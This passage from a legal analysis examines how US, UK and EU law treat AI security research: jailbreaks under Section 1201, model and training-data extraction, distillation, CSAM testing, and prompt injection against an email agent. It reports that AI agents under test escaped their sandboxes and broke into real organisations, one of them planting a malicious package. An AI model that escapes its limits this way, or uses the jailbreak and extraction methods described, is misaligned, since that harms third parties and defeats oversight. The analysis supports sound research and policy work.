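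Register Perlmutter doubted that rate limits are access controls, because they require users to refrain from doing something, while the definition concerns information that users supply. Researchers often get around rate-limit errors by making a script wait longer after each one, a method that OpenAI's documentation teaches. Perlmutter thought this was closer to obeying the limit than to evading it. Switching between internet addresses looks more like evasion. On that method, Perlmutter relied on a case in which a website had blocked traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court rejected the Section 1201 claim because people could still reach the site through other providers. Perlmutter acknowledged that the evidence on address switching was thin.

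An AI model's safeguards include filters, system prompts and training that makes the model refuse requests. Perlmutter wrote that none of these requires the user to enter a key or anything like one, and that an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system seems to process it like any other prompt. The technique closest to traditional circumvention was adding a string of apparent gibberish to a request so that the model no longer refuses it. Perlmutter doubted that even this bypassed the model's training any more than clever wording does. Some researchers had also weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. Since harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals too, Perlmutter thought it unlikely that a court would regard the original training as an effective lock.

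This reasoning applies less well to filters than to rate limits. A filter stands between the user and an answer, and rewording a request to get past it sounds a lot like avoiding a technical measure. The disc-encryption bodies gave a better reason for leaving jailbreaks out of Section 1201. They pointed out that getting around a guardrail gives the user no more access to the underlying copyrighted work than before, because the same software answers the researcher whether the model refuses or complies.

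The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register has to consult, sided with the researchers in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) and supported an exemption that would apply even without the system owner's authorisation. It agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumvention if developers had trained the model not to reveal it.

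NTIA had a point, because a system prompt may be long and original enough for copyright. Perlmutter replied briefly that Section 1201 was unlikely to cover jailbreaks as the researchers had described them. She might have added that a lock, as Section 1201 defines it, has an authorised way in, whereas a model trained to keep its system prompt secret from everyone has none. No court seems to have settled the question.

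Even if Perlmutter was wrong about some techniques, the petitioners still had to show that Section 1201 was holding back their research. She concluded that it was not. A developer could close an account, change a model in the middle of a study or withhold technical data even if Section 1201 did not exist. In one study the petitioners cited, researchers limited their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. They did not say they feared copyright law. The artist whom Midjourney kept banning opened two more accounts and finished the project, and Perlmutter saw no evidence that the company had threatened a claim under Section 1201.

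### What the refusal settles

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, described the refusal as a finding that the research lay outside Section 1201, not as a statement of policy. In some ways, the refusal is better for researchers than an exemption would have been. An exemption expires after three years and comes with conditions, and Perlmutter feared that granting one would imply that any test outside those conditions was illegal. The refusal should also help anyone charged with a crime, since prosecutors would find it hard to prove that people knew they were breaking a law that the Copyright Office had said probably did not apply to them.

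The Office's opinion is based on what the petitioners submitted in 2023 and 2024, and judges do not have to follow it. A researcher who relies on it and loses has no exemption, and it offers no protection from a contract claim or the CFAA. Developers may also change their safeguards in ways that weaken the Register's reasoning. If they lift refusals only for verified users, the proof of identity looks much more like the "application of information" that Section 1201 requires.

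The clearest gap, which Register Perlmutter never had to address, concerns bias testing of encrypted AI models on personal devices. Suppose a phone's owner decrypts a model stored on it to find out whether the model treats some dialects worse than others. Decrypting the model is plainly circumvention. Because the owner lawfully acquired the phone, the security-research exemption would apply if the aim were to find a security flaw, but it may well not apply to a test for bias. NTIA had asked Perlmutter to interpret that exemption as covering at least some bias research, but she declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it.

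Publishing tools carries a separate legal risk because temporary exemptions cover the act of circumvention but not trafficking in circumvention tools. A list of jailbreak prompts should be safe to publish if jailbreaks are not circumvention, but a program that decrypts a model stored on a phone might not be, even if its author had an exemption to use it.

### The rules for 2027 to 2030

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives August 24, 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On October 28 the Office published a notice sorting the proposals into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names classes on captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption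 to Legally Rip Anime Content*, describes a group of petitions about replacement copies of films and shows. Neither article mentions a new proposal to exempt AI testing, but neither lists all ten classes, so one of the others could cover it.

Gayed also quotes the Office as confirming in the notice that an existing exemption for text and data mining lets researchers at nonprofit institutions bypass locks to compile training data for AI models. A university team may therefore have clearer permission to bypass locks when building a model than when testing one for bias.

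The Office also intends to renew the security-research exemption in its current form. If the Librarian agrees, the exemption will until October 2030 still cover only research into security flaws, on devices that researchers have lawfully acquired or systems they have permission to test. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and hearings will follow in the spring.

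### Four of the test cases under Section 1201

Under the Register's reasoning, the jailbreak from a valid account in Case B is not circumvention, so it is neither a crime nor grounds for a civil claim under Section 1201. The risk is higher if the prompt is meant to extract the system prompt, because a court could prefer NTIA's view. Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove that the tester acted willfully and for gain.

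Copyright law and hacking law can treat the same conduct very differently. In Case C, opening a new account after a ban carries a serious risk under the CFAA, but Perlmutter considered this tactic and found it outside Section 1201.

For the large-scale extraction in Case E, spacing the queries out or spreading them over several internet addresses is probably not circumvention. The training data is more complicated, because a passage that the model has memorised, such as a newspaper article, may well be a copyrighted work. But the newspaper usually owns that copyright, and the definition requires a filter to control access with the copyright owner's authority. A filter that the developer added on its own initiative lacks that authority, though a licensing deal in which the newspaper insisted on the filter could change that. The model's size and number of layers are facts, which copyright does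 not protect.

Of the four cases, only Case F is likely to involve circumvention, and only in the version where the researcher exploits a flaw to get past the login on a company server. That bypasses an access control, and the security-research exemption does not help because the server belongs to someone else. If the researcher instead uses a leaked key, the credential is valid, and most of the trial courts that Perlmutter cited would not call that circumvention, even though it is plainly unauthorised access under the CFAA. To bring a criminal charge for the server break-in, a prosecutor would also need to show commercial or financial gain. It would be a strained argument to say that someone who wanted only to publish the results gained in this way, though free use of a model not yet on sale might count as something of value.

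## Copying a model through its answers

A researcher can get a model to recite its training data or reveal part of its design without entering the developer's servers. The developer may still call this theft, because the researcher obtains something the company spent heavily to make and meant to keep to itself. The CFAA and Section 1201 mostly concern how someone gained access, so trade secret law, which concerns what they took, comes closer to a developer's complaint about Case E, the large-scale extraction.

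### What the answers reveal

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) described a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and produce ordinary web text, some of it memorised from its training data. Until then, ChatGPT had seemed to repeat almost none of that data. They compared the output with nine terabytes of public web data and counted only long exact matches as memorised. With $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, and estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as many. They told OpenAI on August 30, seven weeks after finding the flaw, and waited 90 days before publishing.

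Answers can also reveal how a developer built a model. Before choosing each word, a language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. It calculates those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's width. If the width is 2,048, every set of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. Once someone has collected enough sets, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of sets needed to reach that point is the width. The same data reveals the model's final layer, up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the scores alone.

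In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models from their answers for under $20. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the width and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy of ChatGPT.

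Distillation uses a model's answers directly as training material for another model. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers collected outputs from OpenAI and Cohere embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that search engines can compare. They then used these outputs to train accurate imitations cheaply, which they called "thief models." These models behave like the originals but have their own weights.

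More recent work has targeted the step-by-step reasoning that developers hide from users. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, recovered such reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models and disclosed the flaw. *EchoCoT* (2026), another study of hidden reasoning, had approval from an ethics board, used only public test questions and reported its findings to the same three companies. The prompts that worked best on commercial models are being withheld.

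### Is it a stolen trade secret?

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. The first, economic espionage, applies to people who intend or know that their act will benefit a foreign government, and carries up to 15 years in prison. The second, ordinary trade secret theft under Section 1832, carries up to ten. To convict someone under Section 1832, a prosecutor must prove that the information was a trade secret, that the defendant knowingly took it in one of several listed ways, that the defendant meant it to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and that the defendant intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

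Information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Ordinary chatbot answers fail this test because anyone with an account can get them, as Sokhansanj points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). The training text that Nasr and colleagues confirmed they had extracted was not secret either, because it was already on the public web, though a complete list of OpenAI's training data might be a trade secret.

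Whether a model's width is a trade secret is a closer question. Developers withhold such details, partly for competitive reasons. A defendant could argue that the width is readily ascertainable because anyone can learn it with $20 of queries. The developer could reply that inventing the method took a team of specialists.

A model's hidden reasoning is the most promising material for a trade secret claim based on querying, because a developer that encrypts it has plainly tried to keep it secret. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the trade secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain full reasoning chains, but saw no evidence that this was happening. A month later, Panfilov and colleagues showed that it was possible.

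The civil and criminal rules differ on how someone may obtain a secret. The chapter on trade secrets, which the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, reproduces in full, lets owners sue over misappropriation. Misappropriation usually requires improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. The civil definition of improper means expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it. Calculating a model's width from its answers fits that description well. It may still breach the developer's terms, but it is less clear that a breach makes the method improper.

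Section 1832 has no such exception. It lists acts such as copying a secret "without authorization" or obtaining it by "fraud, artifice, or deception", and doesn't use the phrase "improper means". A researcher charged with a crime could still rely on the definition of a trade secret, which is the same in civil and criminal cases and excludes what people can readily find out by proper means. It would also be strange to imprison someone for conduct that wouldn't support a civil lawsuit. But a prosecutor could argue that the statute applies, especially if the researcher lied to get an account.

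The number of answers collected may also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes from a website. The defendants had allegedly gathered enough of the company's database to threaten its business. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not apply to distillation, because it concerned an existing database and allegations of copied code. That seems right for answers a model composes on request. Memorised training data is more like a database, however, so *Compulife* would pose a greater legal risk to a researcher who extracted a large part of a confidential, licensed collection.

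The intent requirement protects academics better than any of these arguments. Someone who wants to warn the public about leaking data is not trying to use a secret for anyone's economic benefit, and reporting the flaw before publication is good evidence of that. The defence is weaker for people who work for a competitor. Several of the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data were at Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that Google used the results commercially, but a prosecutor would ask whether it did. Publishing a rival's secret design could also benefit competitors in ways the researcher foresaw, though foreseeing a benefit is not the same as intending it.

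The Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity could help a researcher who extracts evidence that a developer trained on illegal material, but it does not cover publishing that evidence in a conference paper or excuse unlawful access. The Congressional Research Service (2014) notes that prosecutors can often also charge a trade secret defendant under the CFAA or the wire fraud statute, which punishes schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications.

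### Answers without an author

Copyright may not prevent this kind of copying, because it protects works by human authors. A model cannot be an author, so an answer has copyright only if a person contributed enough creative expression to it. For extracted answers, that person would most likely be the researcher who wrote the prompts, not the developer. Distillation also doesn't reproduce the developer's software code, since the distiller never sees it.

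Sokhansanj warns against filling this gap by treating answers as the developer's property, because developers could then control what people do with text that the developers did not write. It would also be awkward for these companies to argue for such a right. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that they face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers for training on other people's work without permission.

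### The accusations of 2026

Commercial distillation attracts most of the political interest in extraction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks.

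The US government took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that an April memo from the White House science office described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In July the office's head, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, without explaining how the government knew. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies. The agencies estimated the scale at billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) across millions of interactions since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation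 Attacks*.

The ministry has a point about distillation. Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models. Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, though it had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February figures. The evidence of fake accounts is more specific, and using them may well be illegal whatever their purpose. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban is in much the same position under the CFAA as the researcher in Case C.

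Some of the consequences have already affected researchers. Anthropic responded by tightening identity checks for its security research programmes and educational accounts, which it said were among the routes fraudsters exploited most. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed both companies and researchers for cloning attempts, one of which involved over 100,000 requests. The September advisory suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but inform legitimate researchers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. This could ruin a study if the developer had not recognised the customer as a researcher.

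### What Congress has proposed

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the House in April, is the main bill against unauthorised distillation. The Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. It had apparently gone no further by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it.

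Under the bill as introduced, the purpose of a "model extraction attack" must be to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The attack must also involve bypassing access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs for such a purpose. Officials may infer the purpose from factors including the volume and pattern of queries.

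The study of ChatGPT's memorised data would fall outside this definition, because nobody was building another model. The extraction of OpenAI's final layers would too, because OpenAI had approved it. The thief models would fall within it, because the researchers trained them on another company's outputs and the only exception is for activity that the owner permits, with none for research. The definition also has no minimum scale and does not require a commercial motive. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) criticises the definition as too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service.

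The bill applies to foreign persons, which limits the harm it could do. An American academic would not be covered, but a researcher in Zurich or Toronto could be. Although much of the bill concerns China and Russia, its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack on a US-owned model. That definition could cover useful research. For example, Sokhansanj wants the government to study whether distillation removes safeguards, but a foreign university that tested this on a closed American model without permission would be carrying out an attack under the bill.

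The bill as introduced does not make extraction a crime. It would create a public list of attackers and let the president freeze their American assets. Officials would also consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the people and organisations on it. People could still face criminal liability indirectly, because wilfully breaching US sanctions is a crime. An American co-author who kept paying a sanctioned colleague, for example, might be guilty of it.

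A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. According to Johnson's article, the bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. The standards would address entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition of distillation attacks could matter to researchers even without penalties, because developers might base their detection systems and terms of service on it.

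### Case E and a stolen copy of the weights

If the researcher in Case E uses one account in their own name and reports what they find, a conviction for trade secret theft is unlikely. Public text that the model has memorised is not secret, though facts about the model's structure might be. Either way, the researcher does not plan to profit from the findings or help a competitor. The risk rises if the target is hidden reasoning or licensed data, if the researcher creates false identities to get more answers, or if a rival company is paying for the work. The House bill would not apply unless the researcher was foreign and used the answers to build or improve another model, though heavy, repetitive traffic might lead officials to suspect that purpose.

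Taking the weights themselves is a much simpler case. The person copies a file that the developer keeps behind access controls, and Section 1832 expressly covers downloading a secret without authorisation. Reverse engineering is not a defence, because the person has taken the weights directly and can run them at once. The section applies even if the developer has not released the model. After an appeals court held that it did not cover a theft of computer code, Congress widened it in 2012 to protect secrets related to products or services "intended for use" in commerce.

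A prosecutor would still have to prove intent to benefit someone economically, so a person who breaks into a server and copies the weights purely to study them might escape a trade secret conviction. But they would be guilty of unauthorised access under the CFAA, almost certainly as a felony given the value of a leading model's weights.

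## When the developer's consent is not enough

Hacking, copyright and trade secret law mostly protect the developer's own computers, software and secrets, so a developer can remove much of the legal risk by agreeing to a test. It cannot waive laws that protect other people. Suppose the developer in Case B gives the researcher written permission to jailbreak its image generator. The CFAA and the terms of service are then no longer a problem. But if the researcher tests whether the model will produce child sexual abuse material, and it does, the researcher may have committed a serious crime, and the developer's permission is no defence.

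A test can also reach a computer that belongs to someone else. In the summer of 2026, models that the largest developers were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

### Images that are illegal to make

In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech complicates the law on AI-generated abuse images. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appear to show children but involve no real child. Congress responded with a narrower offence, Section 1466A, which covers obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The law firm Traverse Legal notes in *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* that prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, analysed the constitutional limits in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). Pfefferkorn concludes, as summarised in *New Paper on AI-Generated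 CSAM* (2024), that the Constitution protects some of this material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of real teenage girls.

The protected category is little help to a tester, who cannot know before the model answers whether the image will be obscene or resemble a real child. The tester may be liable even if the model refuses, because the federal offence includes attempts. Someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police has a narrow defence to a possession charge. However, a systematic test could easily produce three or more, and the defence does not cover making them.

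No federal law protects companies or researchers who test AI systems for child sexual abuse material, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, would do more of this testing but holds back because nobody is sure which parts are legally risky, said David Rust-Smith, one of its engineers. When Thorn's own models perform badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material.

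Testers can get around the problem by testing a model's abilities separately. Thorn believes that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can also produce abuse images, so testers can learn something without making any. Developers might try to remove one of these abilities by filtering the training data, but preliminary work by Georgetown computer scientist Elissa Redmiles and colleagues suggests that this may not be enough. After they filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, the model could still combine that concept with others, as in their harmless example of a child wearing glasses. Indirect tests can therefore show more easily that a model is dangerous than that a safeguard works.

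Pfefferkorn would prefer Congress to pass a short, narrow safe harbour. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did for security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work on a large scale.

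A safe harbour might also attract offenders who pose as safety staff. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would make impostors easier to exclude. That limit would also exclude most third-party researchers, including academics who want to check a company's assurances about its own model. A licensing scheme could protect some of these researchers without opening the defence to anyone who claims to be doing research.

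In January 2026, after xAI's Grok chatbot generated sexualised images of real people, Pfefferkorn renewed the call in a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. Pfefferkorn argued that current laws fail to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and wanted Congress to hold hearings immediately. The closest federal bill appears to be the PROACTIV AI Data Act. According to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), it would encourage developers to find, remove and report known abuse images in their training data. That is different from testing what a finished model can generate. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Washington see protection for testers as a favour to big technology companies that they think should be punished.

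States have moved faster to ban AI-generated abuse material than to protect testing. Dozens have laws on such material, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2025). Arkansas is among those that exempt adversarial testing from a possession law, but a tester there could still face federal charges. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states to allow a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work and to clarify when an attempt is a crime. Under a federal safe harbour, a tester could still face state charges unless Congress also prevented states from prosecuting the same test.

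### Testing with the British government's permission

In Britain, it is a crime to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, even if they are computer-generated. The Home Office acknowledged in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that this left companies unable to test their models' safeguards, or able to do so only at serious legal risk. On November 12, 2025, the government proposed a way to authorise particular testers. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. In the first ten months of 2025, the IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material, each of them a web page, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. The number of images and videos on those pages fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but more of them were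 in the most severe category.

Parliament included the scheme in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets ministers create defences for people they have authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or to investigate whether someone built it for that purpose. The defences can cover abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They can also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions. A group of experts is to help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

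Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it does not authorise anyone by itself. Ministers first have to write regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can then authorise individual testers without another vote. They do not appear to have made the regulations yet, and until they do, no tester can rely on the new defence.

Section 111 does not require the tester to work for the developer or have its agreement. A university team or a charity could therefore get the government's permission to test a company's model against the company's wishes, though the fees might deter a small team. The defence would cover only the offences listed in the Act, which do not include those under the Computer Misuse Act. If the company closed the team's account, the government's authorisation would not give the team a right to open another.

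The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model or other tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers. A researcher who downloads one of these models to study it would still possess it. Anyone charged has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a researcher might well succeed with this defence. But they would need a separate defence for any images the model produced.

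Sharing a model can be risky in other countries too. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that under German law people who provide a model, including researchers, may be criminally liable for abuse images that its users generate, even if the terms of service forbid such use. Goger works for the Bavarian office that prosecutes cybercrime, so the warning deserves some attention from academics who publish modified models alongside their papers.

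### Tests that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems. They compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute among the other organisations that disclosed, within a few weeks, serious failures to contain agents.

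Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, a model put a malicious package in a public software repository, which endangered people uninvolved in the test. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

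Meta's model broke into one company, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini entered three, according to the Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). By October, such incidents had become "seemingly routine", according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), which links to a Reuters report that OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government systems.

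The developers had authorised these tests on their own models, but that gave them no right to enter Hugging Face's computers or anyone else's.

### Who intended the break-in?

Unauthorised access is a crime under the CFAA only if it is intentional, and under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson writes that nobody at the companies told the agents to hack the victims. In Anthropic's tests, the staff wanted to see what the models could do in a cyberattack but thought the targets were simulated. A person who makes that mistake has not knowingly entered someone else's computer.

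Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the companies should not escape liability so easily. Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Anthropic's account would also read badly with the same change, since an employee who ignored signs that the targets were real could hardly claim an innocent mistake.

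This is a good argument that the victims suffered the kind of harm that hacking law exists to prevent. It is a weaker argument that the companies are guilty under the present law, because changing the word also supplies the missing state of mind. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees do on its behalf, but only if a person committed the crime. The Ninth Circuit had recently called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, not a person. If OpenAI's agents are also tools, it is easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but harder to say that it meant to.

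Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that the current CFAA was not the right basis for charges. Bailey also doubted that amending it would help, since such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, took a stricter view, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its models might do this. After several incidents, Kajunju argued, the next one would be "at a minimum knowing".

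Kajunju is right that later incidents are harder to excuse. But knowing that a test might go wrong is closer to recklessness than to intention, and the CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage still requires intentional access. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if staff knew that a particular sandbox was open to the internet and ran the test anyway, or if they watched an agent enter a real company's server and let it continue.

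British law has a similar limit. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organisation is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. That makes it easier to convict a company whose head of research approves an illegal test. It would not help prosecutors much where an agent did something that no manager intended.

Other remedies do not depend on intention in the same way. A victim could sue for negligence, arguing that the company failed to take reasonable care. Some of Johnson's interviewees thought the Federal Trade Commission could treat these break-ins as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Either remedy seems to fit a badly secured test better than a hacking charge does.

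Politicians have mostly proposed new controls on developers. On July 23, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the Hugging Face incident. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House Democrat later circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). As reported, none of these proposals would change the intention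 requirement in the CFAA.

Independent researchers who test agents could cause the same kind of accident, with less money and fewer lawyers to deal with it. The developer's permission would not protect them from a claim by the victim. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for instance, cannot authorise a security specialist to use Claude on a stranger's server. A researcher who genuinely believed the sandbox was closed would have much the same defence as the developers, but would lose it if they noticed the mistake and kept the agent running to see what happened.

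### Whose consent covers what

Four parties may have to agree before a test is lawful, and each can give permission only for what it controls. Case D, the hidden message to an email agent, involves all four.

| Whose consent | What it can permit | Test mailbox with invented files | Stranger's mailbox with real files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Use of its model and servers, including methods its terms forbid | Missing, unless a bug bounty or agreement covers the test | Would not extend to the mailbox |
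| Whoever controls the computer or account | Entry to that computer or account | The researcher controls the mailbox, within the email provider's rules | Missing |
| People whose data is exposed | Reading and copying their private information | Not needed | Missing |
| The state | Acts that would be crimes even if everyone else agreed | Not needed | No scheme for private researchers |

With the test mailbox, the developer is the only party likely to object. If it agrees, for example through a bug bounty that covers hidden instructions, very little legal risk remains. If it doesn't, the researcher has probably breached a contract and is otherwise in much the same position as in Case B.

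The developer's consent matters much less in the case of the stranger's mailbox. Even a bug bounty that invited researchers to attack the agent "in real conditions" could not authorize access to a customer's private files. The researcher also could not rely on the argument that may protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which is that their staff did not choose the victims. The researcher picked this person's mailbox and wrote the message to get files out of it.

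The stranger could agree to take part, which would settle most of the hacking question. But if an employer controls the mailbox, the employee's permission might not be enough. The files may also contain other people's medical details or private letters, and the mailbox's owner cannot always waive those people's rights. A researcher who wants to test the agent on somebody else's account would do better to recruit a volunteer, open a new mailbox for them and fill it with invented files.

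## Unauthorised access and research defences in Britain and Europe

Taking files from a stranger's mailbox is a crime in Britain and the European Union too. British and EU law differ more from US law on tests to which only the developer objects. Since *Van Buren*, American courts have considered whether the computer, or the relevant part of it, was open to the tester. In Britain, liability depends on whether someone entitled to control the computer consented, and a person can commit the basic offence without bypassing any security measure. EU law does not require member states to punish unauthorised access unless the person infringed a security measure, and some member states also protect researchers who report flaws.

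### The Computer Misuse Act

Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* largely because of a break-in at Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom. The hackers reached the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox. Prosecutors charged two of them with forgery, but the courts held that forgery law did not cover what they had done.

Section 1 creates the basic offence. A person commits it by making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt need not succeed, so typing a guessed password can be enough. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

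Section 2 covers people who gain unauthorised access in order to commit a further serious offence, such as fraud, and carries up to five years in prison. Section 3, which carries up to ten years, covers people who knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer, intending to impair its operation or being reckless about whether they will. A researcher with a valid account could commit this offence by flooding a model with so many requests that other customers lose the service. Section 3ZA sets a maximum of 14 years, or life in the worst cases, for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to, for example, the economy or national security. Section 3A also makes it an offence to supply a tool in the belief that someone will probably use it for hacking. That could affect a researcher who publishes a jailbreaking program, but only if jailbreaking is itself an offence.

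None of these sections has an exception for good motives. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal through its website and then worried that the site was a fraud. He tested it by adding a few characters to the web address. The judge expressed regret but fined him £400, because he had intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Motive can still reduce a sentence. Glenn Mangham, a student who broke into Facebook's systems in 2011 and copied its source code, said he had always planned to tell the company about the flaws. The Court of Appeal cut his prison term from eight months to four.

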